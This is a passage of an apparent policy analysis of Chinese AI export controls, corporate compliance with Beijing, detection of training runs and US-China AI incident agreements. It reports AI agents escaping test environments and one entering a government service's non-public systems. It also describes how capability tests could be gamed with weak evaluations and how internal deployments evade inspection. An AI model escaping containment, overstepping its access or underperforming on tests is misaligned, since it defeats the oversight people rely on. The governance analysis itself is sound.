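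Protecting know-how explains more of the list. ChinaTalk puts the entries on frontier models, chip design, memory chips and computing clusters mainly under that purpose, and those on hacking and sensitive data mainly under state security. It also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property affects national security, so officials who share his view can pursue both purposes at once.

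A commentary in HK01 interprets the whole package as an effort to protect China's most valuable industrial assets. It says Chinese solar companies used to export technology and production lines, sometimes creating their own competitors. The same worry could apply to AI. Someone who downloads published weights can run a model, but usually doesn't get the training code or the methods for preparing the data. A foreign company that bought the developer would get all of these. This may be why the registration duty covers changes of ownership while ordinary online access remains unrestricted.

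The automatic licences count against this explanation too, since a company could apparently use one to publish valuable software such as DeepInfer. The best answer is that Beijing values the influence that open-source technology brings and mainly wants to prevent private sales and foreign takeovers.

The case for bargaining power rests more on how officials could use the controls than on what they have done. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that in June Washington asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction. HK01 argues that China can now respond to American controls with its own, in fields where it leads. Colville thinks the ministries can now delay, block or redirect future open-source releases.

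MOFCOM denies that the revision targets any country and calls it routine. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance" and showed that Beijing wouldn't stop acting just because relations with the West had steadied. But if work began in the first half of the year, the draft can't have started as retaliation for Amodei's September essay or the November American restrictions on renting chips.

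AI weights would also be a weaker bargaining tool than rare earths. A factory needs new shipments of minerals, whereas a company that has downloaded K3 can keep running it for years. Beijing could threaten only to withhold future models and updates, and withholding them would hurt Chinese developers that compete with American ones by releasing open models.

Protecting know-how seems to be the main purpose of the controls on large models. Safety is a purpose of a few narrower entries, and bargaining power is a useful by-product that could matter more if relations with Washington worsened. If the final catalogue required MOFCOM to see hacking tests before granting an automatic licence, safety would explain the controls on large models much better.

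Before then, Moonshot may want to publish a successor to K3 that can take complete control of a target computer, as the best American models already could in July. If officials treat it as an ordinary large model, Moonshot could get an automatic licence. If they decide that it falls under the ban on AI attack technology, Moonshot could not publish it. Under the current registration system, Moonshot would be the first to judge which entry applied to its model.

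## When firms have obeyed and when they have evaded

A registration system that lets companies classify their own models only works if the companies are willing to obey it. Chinese technology companies have rarely publicly defied a direct order from the central government. They have been more willing to ignore advice, break rules when officials weren't checking, and press for exceptions. Most of the evidence comes from share sales, personal data and chips, so it bears only indirectly on limits for frontier models.

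### Ant and Didi

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have made the sale the largest in history. Ma had criticised financial regulators in a speech ten days earlier. Officials summoned him, and the next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, citing changes in regulation.

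Ant couldn't have disobeyed the suspension, because a company can't list on an exchange that refuses it, so its later conduct is better evidence of its willingness to obey. Ant agreed to reorganise itself under the central bank's supervision, Ma gave up control, and in July 2023 regulators fined the group 7.1 billion yuan (about $1 billion). A share buyback that month valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. Ant accepted the loss, and there is no public sign that it tried to keep the old business going in secret.

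The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC, the internet regulator, had suggested that Didi, a ride-hailing company, postpone its New York listing and check its data security first. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened a security review and stopped the company from registering new users. App stores then removed its app, and officials from seven agencies moved into its offices. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022. That July the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. New users couldn't sign up again until January 2023.

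The CAC said that Didi had collected personal data illegally for seven years, starting in 2015, including 107 million records of passengers' faces. It also accused the company of pretending to comply while evading supervision. The penalty was very heavy, but if the CAC is right, one of China's best-known companies had broken data rules for years before officials had a reason to investigate.

Chinese founders probably learned from the crackdown to take officials' hints seriously. Officials learned how much harsh enforcement can cost, as Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value, and Beijing eased the crackdown as the economy weakened. A leading AI developer in 2026 might reasonably doubt that officials would treat it as they treated Didi, because those officials want the company to catch up with its American competitors.

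### The reversed sale of Manus

The Manus case is closer to frontier AI, although the order concerned who could own the company, not how dangerous its product was. Manus makes an AI agent that engineers in Beijing first developed. In 2025 the company moved to Singapore, cut its Chinese team to a core of technical staff and stopped serving customers in China, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. On 29 December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus.

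Chinese officials called Manus's two founders to Beijing for meetings in March 2026 and then barred them from leaving the country, Quartz (2026) reports, citing Reuters. In a one-sentence announcement on 27 April, the NDRC, the economic planner, said that a security review had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and that the parties must undo it (Xinhua (2026), *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*). Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company under the 2021 review rules (his *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) explains what the ban means for other sales).

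An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China's authority over the deal wasn't obvious. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* reconstructs the legal argument. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly", and Manus had begun with a Beijing company in which the founder still held 28 per cent in early 2025. The NDRC also referred to the "Manus project" rather than naming a company, which may have let it treat the technology, the team and the business as one thing, wherever the companies were registered. The NDRC gave no reasons for its decision, and the law allows no appeal.

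The companies complied within about four months. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Manus's earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the sale, and gave them until 23 August to save copies (notice quoted in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). It became independent again on 1 September, and nobody announced a fine.

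Everyone involved had a strong reason to obey. The founders couldn't leave China, Tencent has most of its business there, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Nor could anyone have hidden the sale. But officials could only partly check whether it had been undone. Chambers doubts that anyone can fully undo a completed AI deal, because teams and systems have already merged. Meta could return the shares and delete the files, but its engineers had worked alongside Manus staff for months and would remember what they had learned.

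Moving abroad hasn't protected Manus from Beijing, and the October draft export controls would make the same route harder for others. ChinaTalk explains that under the draft, a sale like Manus's to Meta would need an export licence even if the company had already moved its legal home. Moonshot moved its legal home back to the mainland to sell shares, and Manus itself considered becoming a joint venture registered in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

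### Refusals and missing labels

Companies' obedience is easiest to measure by what their chatbots refuse to answer. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating them many times. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. Some of the difference could come from training on an already censored internet, so not every refusal reflects a decision to comply. But a gap that wide is hard to explain without the approval test, which requires a model to refuse nearly all forbidden questions before its launch.

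Companies have done worse at labelling AI-generated content, which the law has required since September 2025. A three-month investigation in Beijing that ended in December 2025 found that platforms had not disclosed that some hosts were AI-generated. In February 2026 the CAC said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Many people probably broke the rule, but these figures don't measure what share of AI content is labelled. Independent audits of Chinese platforms are scarce. In a 2025 test outside China, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on large platforms, including ByteDance's TikTok, and the platforms labelled only about 30 per cent.

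Chatbots are easier to check than video platforms, which helps explain why firms follow the rules more closely on chatbots. Loyalty to the Party doesn't explain it, because the same companies run both. A regulator can ask a chatbot a thousand questions in an afternoon, but to find an unlabelled AI video, it first has to notice that AI made it. Companies have the same problem with millions of uploads a day from tools they don't control, so some missing labels are failures of detection rather than defiance.

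### Orders to stop buying Nvidia chips

Beijing's guidance on Nvidia chips is the best available test of whether AI companies will follow an instruction that slows their training. Officials want to build up Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, but Nvidia's chips are better for training large models.

The companies obeyed quickly when the instruction was specific and the chip was mediocre. In September 2025 the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits, and to cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* reports that they told their suppliers to stop work on the chip.

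DeepSeek had already tried to follow more demanding guidance. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. Training repeatedly hit technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and released the model late. It faced no public penalty. The company seems to have made a real attempt, then put its model ahead of the guidance. By late 2026 it was trying again with its V5 model, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

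The H200 was a much harder test because it is far more powerful. After Trump allowed the sales in December 2025, Chinese companies ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, or some $54 billion in total. Officials first asked companies to pause orders, fearing that they would stockpile chips before Beijing had decided what to allow (Agarwal (2026), *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips*). The following week they summoned the companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary, and they told customs agents not to let it in. One person briefed on the meetings called the instruction "basically a ban for now" (Asia Financial, *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*).

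Chinese officials reportedly limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips to "necessary" cases. They didn't explain what "necessary" meant, probably so that they could relax the rule later, as The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests. They relaxed it about two weeks later by letting ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 chips, while other companies joined a queue, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

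Chinese firms did not receive many Nvidia H200 chips even after they had official permission to buy them. In May the United States cleared about ten firms to buy the chips, but the firms pulled back and the deals stalled (Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*). In July Chinese officials said they would allow limited purchases if each company explained how many chips it wanted and why (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing for training. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to The Standard. In November Beijing was still holding up about 600,000 in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

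Beijing controlled what crossed the border fairly well, and customs officers did much of the enforcement. It was less successful at changing what companies wanted. Liu (2026) reports in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* that AI companies were buying more Chinese chips by July under direct pressure from officials. Tencent still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. The Straits Times reports in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* that after Washington restricted rented computing in November, Tencent considered moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers but had not decided on an amount.

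None of these accounts mentions a penalty for a company that bought too many Nvidia chips. Companies kept asking for more chips, and officials, who also wanted better Chinese models, kept granting part of what they asked for. This was lobbying within the rules more than disobedience, but it would weaken a limit on training in much the same way.

### Breaking American rules

Chinese companies have evaded American chip controls on a large scale, but this is weak evidence that they would evade Beijing's limits too, because smuggling chips helps them build better models, which Beijing mostly wants. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese builders have put together several large computing clusters with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek smuggled Nvidia chips on a massive scale.

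Much of the supposed evasion was also legal, and a company that trained in Malaysia could be obeying both the American and Chinese governments. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in a foreign data centre without breaking American rules (Singh, *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*). The Standard reports that Beijing encouraged companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would face less competition at home.

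Smuggling a chip into China defies Beijing as well as Washington when Chinese officials have barred the same chip. In October 2025, according to the Financial Times, Chinese customs teams began checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips that officials had discouraged companies from buying. Anyone who smuggled an H200 past them in January 2026 would have defied both governments. There is little public evidence of how often this happened.

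The smuggling shows that Chinese developers and their suppliers can hide purchases worth billions of dollars from a foreign government, and want computing power badly enough to take the risk. Hindustan Times reports that some are now exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious Chinese ties. They could try similar methods against Beijing, but Chinese police can search their offices and detain their managers, which American officials can't do.

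### What predicts obedience

These cases differ most in how easily officials could see a breach. Neither Ant's listing nor Meta's ownership of Manus could have been kept secret, and both companies gave way. Breaches were much harder to see in Didi's handling of data, where they lasted for years, and in the labelling of videos, where they remain common. The cost of obeying seems to matter mainly when a firm can hide a breach, since Ant obeyed at a far greater cost than any company pays to label its videos.

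Firms are also more likely to obey clear instructions. Companies cancelled orders for a chip that the CAC had named, but when officials told them to buy the H200 only if necessary, each company could argue that its purchase was necessary. Didi was punished after it treated a suggestion as optional, but a company that followed every official's suggestions would struggle to operate.

Officials also have to agree on what they want. The NDRC and the commerce ministry both acted against the Manus sale. But officials disagreed over the H200, with some wanting to protect chipmakers and others wanting stronger models, and the rule changed several times in a year. Local governments can undermine a national rule more directly. The Party secretary of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, gave a cryptocurrency-mining company subsidies and cheap electricity while the central government was trying to discourage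 mining, and had officials alter the power statistics to hide it. A court jailed him for life in 2023 for this and for taking bribes.

Finally, a company obeys more willingly if its competitors must do the same. Chinese content rules apply to every public chatbot in China, so a company that follows them doesn't lose domestic customers to a competitor whose chatbot speaks more freely. By contrast, the H200 approvals went to three large companies first, which gave other companies a reason to demand the same treatment.

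These patterns come from a handful of cases. Public cases probably understate how often firms evade orders, because regulators publicise their successes and companies that evade an order successfully don't announce it.

### Applying the tests to five kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | Can officials see a breach? | Is the order clear? | Do officials agree? | Cost to the company | Are competitors bound? |
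|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Yes, by asking questions | Mostly | Yes | Low | Yes, in China |
| Deployment | Yes for public services; harder inside other companies | Usually | Mostly | Moderate | Yes, in China |
| Release or export of weights | Yes, but often too late | Yes, if it names a threshold | No, because Xi supports open-source AI | High for DeepSeek and Moonshot | Chinese companies only |
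| Dangerous capability | Only with good tests | Not yet | Nobody is clearly in charge | High for the leading developer | Chinese companies only |
| Training | Probably for the largest runs in China | Yes, if it counts computation | Unlikely while China is behind | Very high | Chinese companies only |

Companies would probably obey limits on content and public deployment, as they mostly do now. Most would probably also obey a ban on publishing weights, even though it would hurt some of them badly, because everyone could see who had broken it. DeepSeek couldn't upload a famous model in secret, and its founder lives in China, where the authorities could punish him. But a single breach would be permanent. If one angry engineer leaked a model's weights, the model would stay available to anyone, even if every other developer obeyed the ban.

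Capability limits are easier to evade quietly, because a company can avoid finding out what its model can do. If a high score for hacking would block a release, the developer has a reason to run a short test with poor tools and record a low score. An official would have to repeat the test more thoroughly to notice. Without independent testing, a developer could technically comply with a capability limit and still release a model that the limit was meant to block.

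Training limits would hurt companies the most, so companies would be strongly tempted to cheat. But large training runs depend on a small number of chip suppliers and data centres, which would help officials catch a company that tried.

### How officials could find a forbidden training run

Large training runs need thousands of chips working closely together for weeks. A rough calculation shows how visible this would be. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. If ByteDance used 10,000 of them, about the number it had received by August, for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest any Chinese developer is thought to have done, the time needed would be:

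(2 × 10^25) ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

Including servers and cooling, each chip uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole run would draw about 14 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres use that much. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need 50,000 chips and about 70 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide.

Chinese officials have much of the information they would need to start looking for frontier training runs. They approve H200 purchases one request at a time, and Business Standard (2026) reports that orders still needed separate NDRC approval in August. Each company must also say what the chips are for. Huawei knows who buys its largest systems. State-owned telecom operators run many of the data centres, and local governments review the energy use of big ones before construction. An agency that combined these records could probably list most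 of the places in mainland China that could host a frontier training run.

It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing. A data centre that serves chatbot users can draw as much power as one that trains a model. Training tends to use power steadily day and night, with brief dips when the chips pause together, while demand from users rises and falls with waking hours. But developers now do a growing share of training by letting a model practise tasks, and this looks more like ordinary use. A company could also split a training run into stages or mix it with other work.

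China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows how well officials can enforce a rule using power records. Like AI training, mining needs many machines running constantly, and local governments searched for it after Beijing ordered a crackdown in 2021. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero that July but was back above 20 per cent by September. Some of the apparent recovery may have come from miners who had been disguising their location all along, but either way a good deal of the industry survived the ban. Miners had an advantage over AI developers because they could scatter their machines among small sites, whereas training a large model across many distant sites is difficult and slow.

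Training abroad was a bigger gap in state oversight. Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing available to Chinese companies, according to *Jensen Huang is back*, in The Straits Times. Chinese inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. The American restrictions of November are closing much of this gap. If companies have to train at home on Huawei chips, Chinese officials will be able to see and interrupt more of their work.

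The government may learn more about major training runs from people than from power meters. Hundreds of engineers at a company would know about such a run, and such news leaks. In November DeepSeek limited the length of documents that its chatbot would read, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company was moving computing power to training. If reporters could learn this, the government could too. The government's fund also owns a direct stake in DeepSeek, and officials could put inspectors in a developer's offices, as they did at Didi.

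### Dangerous work inside a company

An unsafe internal deployment would be much harder to detect than a large training run. Suppose a developer finishes a powerful model, never releases it and lets thousands of copies write code for its successor. The developer needs no filing number, because the 2023 measures exempt internal use. Its power use looks normal. Most of its staff may not know which permissions the copies have or how often someone checks their work.

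An inspector would have to read access records, interview engineers and test the model. DeepSeek's training system runs millions of sandboxes a day, so the inspector would need software to find suspicious behaviour in the logs. The company would probably have to supply that software or explain how its own works, which would leave officials dependent on the people they were inspecting.

The government could call on some specialists. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for severe risks, but it also builds its own, so a private developer might object to showing it an unreleased system. The CAC's officials have the authority to demand answers, but they have more experience with forbidden content than with models that hide their abilities. Foreign researchers reported that Moonshot's K3 had escaped a test environment. Nothing suggests that a Chinese regulator was looking, though one with the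 same access might also have found the escape.

Engineers could tell officials about dangerous work, but they would risk their jobs and shares and might not know which agency to tell. Officials are more likely to find out through an accident that spreads beyond the company. They would then learn of the deployment after the harm had started, much as they reached Didi's data after seven years.

### Would companies do whatever Beijing says?

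As far as is publicly known, Chinese officials have never ordered a company to stop training a frontier model. Any confident prediction of how DeepSeek or ByteDance would respond to such an order therefore relies on cases of a different kind.

Most of the evidence that companies would do whatever Beijing says comes from the Ant and Manus cases. The government can reach the founders, their money and most of their staff, and companies have given up tens of billions of dollars when officials insisted. If Xi personally ordered every Chinese developer to stop its largest training runs for six months, and officials told data centres to enforce the order, the big companies would probably stop, because they would gain little from open defiance and could lose the whole business.

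Most instructions are vaguer than the one direct order that this view treats as typical, come from one agency among several, and concern things that officials can't easily see. Didi ignored a suggestion of this kind, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when Huawei's chips didn't work well enough. During a long pause, firms would be tempted to commit small breaches. A team could call its training run an experiment, keep it just below the threshold, or improve an existing model that the order didn't cover.

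Competition led companies to order two million H200s before Beijing had decided to allow them, but it didn't defeat the control, because the companies didn't get most of those chips. American restrictions have also slowed Chinese training, even though Washington can't inspect Chinese laboratories. Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times, and Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Beijing has all the means of control that Washington has, and it can also use the police to enforce limits within China.

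Competition would probably undermine a pause more by changing the government's mind than by leading companies to disobey. Chinese officials loosened the H200 rule within two weeks in January and again in July, when a shortage of computing power was holding back training. A pause that applied only to Chinese companies would bring complaints from every developer and every city that had subsidised one, and each new American model would strengthen their case. Most companies could obey while they waited for the order to lapse.

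## What Beijing has agreed with Washington

Beijing would find a limit on AI easier to maintain if American companies had to follow it too, but neither government has publicly proposed a joint limit. The two governments have agreed that people must control nuclear weapons, that officials should hold talks on AI, and that each country needs a way to warn the other about serious incidents. Washington claims they also reached a wider agreement on military decisions, but Beijing hasn't confirmed this.

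| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use them | The same |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on the same subjects, to meet in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
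| Military decisions, November 2026 | A person must be involved in major operations | No mention of the military; AI should stay under human control |

### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. It was an easy commitment, since neither country was known to want AI to launch its nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't limit AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, and neither side proposed a way to verify compliance.

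Officials had also met once in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks, but no regular talks followed. The two governments tried again on 20 September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

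Because He and Bessent are in charge, AI safety is on the same agenda as tariffs. Neither man runs the agencies that would deal with a rogue AI agent, which in China include the CAC and the police. A trade dispute could also end the talks. Beijing has suspended talks over a separate dispute before, in July 2024, when it halted nuclear arms control talks because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan.

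American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' talks ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments then published lists of outcomes that included the dialogue and the channel. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

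The two governments' lists of what they agreed nearly match. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese ministry still wrote "AI". The difference would matter only if someone argued that an ordinary AI agent wasn't superintelligent and so didn't require a warning.

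The channel seemed less certain two months later. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, a weaker commitment than establishing one.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

Chinese officials said little about the next round. On 8 October a journalist asked the foreign ministry when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, according to a Beijing Daily report.

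Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that work on a new round had begun. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary listed neither subject.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but no one has publicly confirmed that it took place. On 3 December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, still described the status of the dialogue and the channel as unclear, and said that He and Bessent didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Officials may have met without announcing it, but governments usually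 publicise a meeting they have promised.

### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi told Trump on 19 November that their countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites the state news agency Xinhua. According to the Chinese account, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI. Washington hadn't yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

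At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump publicly called AI "almost completely good", though he said it needed watching. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This doesn't directly contradict Xi, who had asked for coordination between two governments. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a Fox News report in which Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules.

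The next day, Bessent told the American channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. Later in the interview he mentioned only major operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

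If the rule required a person to be involved in every decision, a drone couldn't choose a target by itself, but if it covered only major operations, a commander might approve an offensive once and let AI choose thousands of targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Trump administration hasn't explained which version it means.

No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, and Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting contains no specific limits on military systems. Bessent was on the trip and is well placed to know what the leaders discussed, but he also presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements.

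Beijing would have lost little by confirming a general statement, because it had published the nuclear commitment in 2024 and its 2021 position paper on military AI already called for human control over weapons. Most likely, Trump and Xi expressed a shared view in conversation and officials never negotiated a text. The Chinese military may also prefer to keep the subject vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does, and requiring a person to approve each decision would slow it down.

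### An AI agent in a power company's network

Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a power company in western China. Something similar happened in Australia, a US ally, in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

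According to Bessent, each government should quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, so Washington would have to warn Beijing. But American officials would normally learn of the escape only if the developer noticed it and told them. The power company might find the intrusion first. For a major incident, China's reporting deadlines mean that the central authorities should know within about 90 minutes that something was in the network, though not whose it was.

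Beijing could then ask Washington whether it knew anything. The public statements don't name an office to call or set a deadline for an American reply. A channel can also fail because one side doesn't want to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

If a Chinese AI agent entered an American power company's network, Beijing would have to give the warning. The agent's developer might not have to tell Beijing, though, because China's reporting rules mainly cover harm to an operator's own network. If someone in a third country downloaded the open weights of Kimi K3 and used the model to break into the power company, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government would necessarily know. The two governments haven't said whether such a copy would count as a Chinese model.

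They haven't defined an incident either. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the power company's case, the threshold could be the agent's entry, its first contact with the control systems, or a blackout. A warning sent only after a blackout would be too late to prevent it, but if every escape counted, each government would have to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures at its own companies.

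Deliberate intrusions are another difficulty, because a government that had sent the agent to spy wouldn't report it. Beijing would also have reason to doubt an American official who called to say the intrusion was accidental, since an attacker might say the same. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it's unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way.

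Washington would have to share evidence to be believed. It could safely tell Beijing when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it was using, which passwords it had taken and whether the developer had shut it down. These details would help the power company's engineers remove the agent. Full logs would be more convincing, but they could reveal how the agent found its way in, and the Chinese government could use the same method elsewhere.

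Beijing would have similar worries about describing its power network to Americans. A 2021 Chinese rule also bars companies and researchers from giving details of unpublished software flaws to any foreign organisation except the maker of the affected product. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to start with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

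The public statements also don't cover what should happen after a warning. Beijing hasn't promised to hold off retaliating while the Americans investigate, and Washington hasn't promised to make the developer turn the agent off. A call within the first few hours would still be better than silence, especially if the officials on both sides already knew each other.

### Equality, the United Nations and American companies

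Beijing wants Washington to treat it as an equal. On 1 December the commerce ministry called for relations based on respect, fairness and parity, and listed the new American limits on overseas computing among its grievances, according to HK01. Two weeks earlier, Mao Ning had objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI when a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She called AI the common wealth of humanity, according to China News Service.

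Equal treatment would matter most if Washington wanted a limit that had to be verified. If American inspectors asked to enter a Chinese data centre, Beijing would presumably demand the same access to American ones.

Xi has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. China would have more influence there than in a group organised by Washington, because it has a veto in the Security Council and good relations with many developing countries. Trump's opposition makes a strong UN regulator very unlikely for now, so Xi can ask for global rules without much risk that Chinese companies will soon have to follow them. But he accepted the incident channel without UN involvement, so he evidently doesn't insist on a UN role in small practical steps.

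Chinese experts also reject limits that American companies design. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful figures with vested interests. Gao Wen, a government adviser who runs a laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount".

Gao's position is closer to the American one than this suggests. According to The Free Press Journal, he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Both men worry about AI changing itself beyond human control, but Amodei would limit the speed of the whole process, while Gao would restrict only certain systems. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that developers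 may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, which is a problem for Gao's approach.

Gong compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules. The comparison supports more regulation than he may have intended, because an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. Chinese aviation regulators have also acted without waiting for Washington. In March 2019, after two crashes, they were the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

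### What the agreements require of Chinese companies

Nothing the two governments have agreed obliges Chinese companies to do anything or limits the models that a firm such as DeepSeek can train, publish or export. The nuclear commitment concerns the armed forces, as does the military agreement, if it exists. The dialogue requires officials to meet, and the channel is for communication between governments.

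Six American companies have further commitments under a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. No Chinese company attended the meeting that set these dates.

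If Beijing wanted the incident channel to work, it would have to make Chinese developers report escaped agents within a short deadline, because it can't warn Washington promptly unless the developer tells it about the escape. It could put this rule in the mandatory agent standard that officials are already drafting. Gong Ke has called for compulsory incident reporting, and for the two countries to agree on which incidents it should cover.

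Filing a report would disrupt a company much less than stopping a training run. But a developer can easily hide an escape that does no visible damage, and it would have a reason to do so if the report might reach Washington, where officials could cite it to justify tighter chip controls. Chinese officials who received the report would have the same worry, so they might not pass it on.
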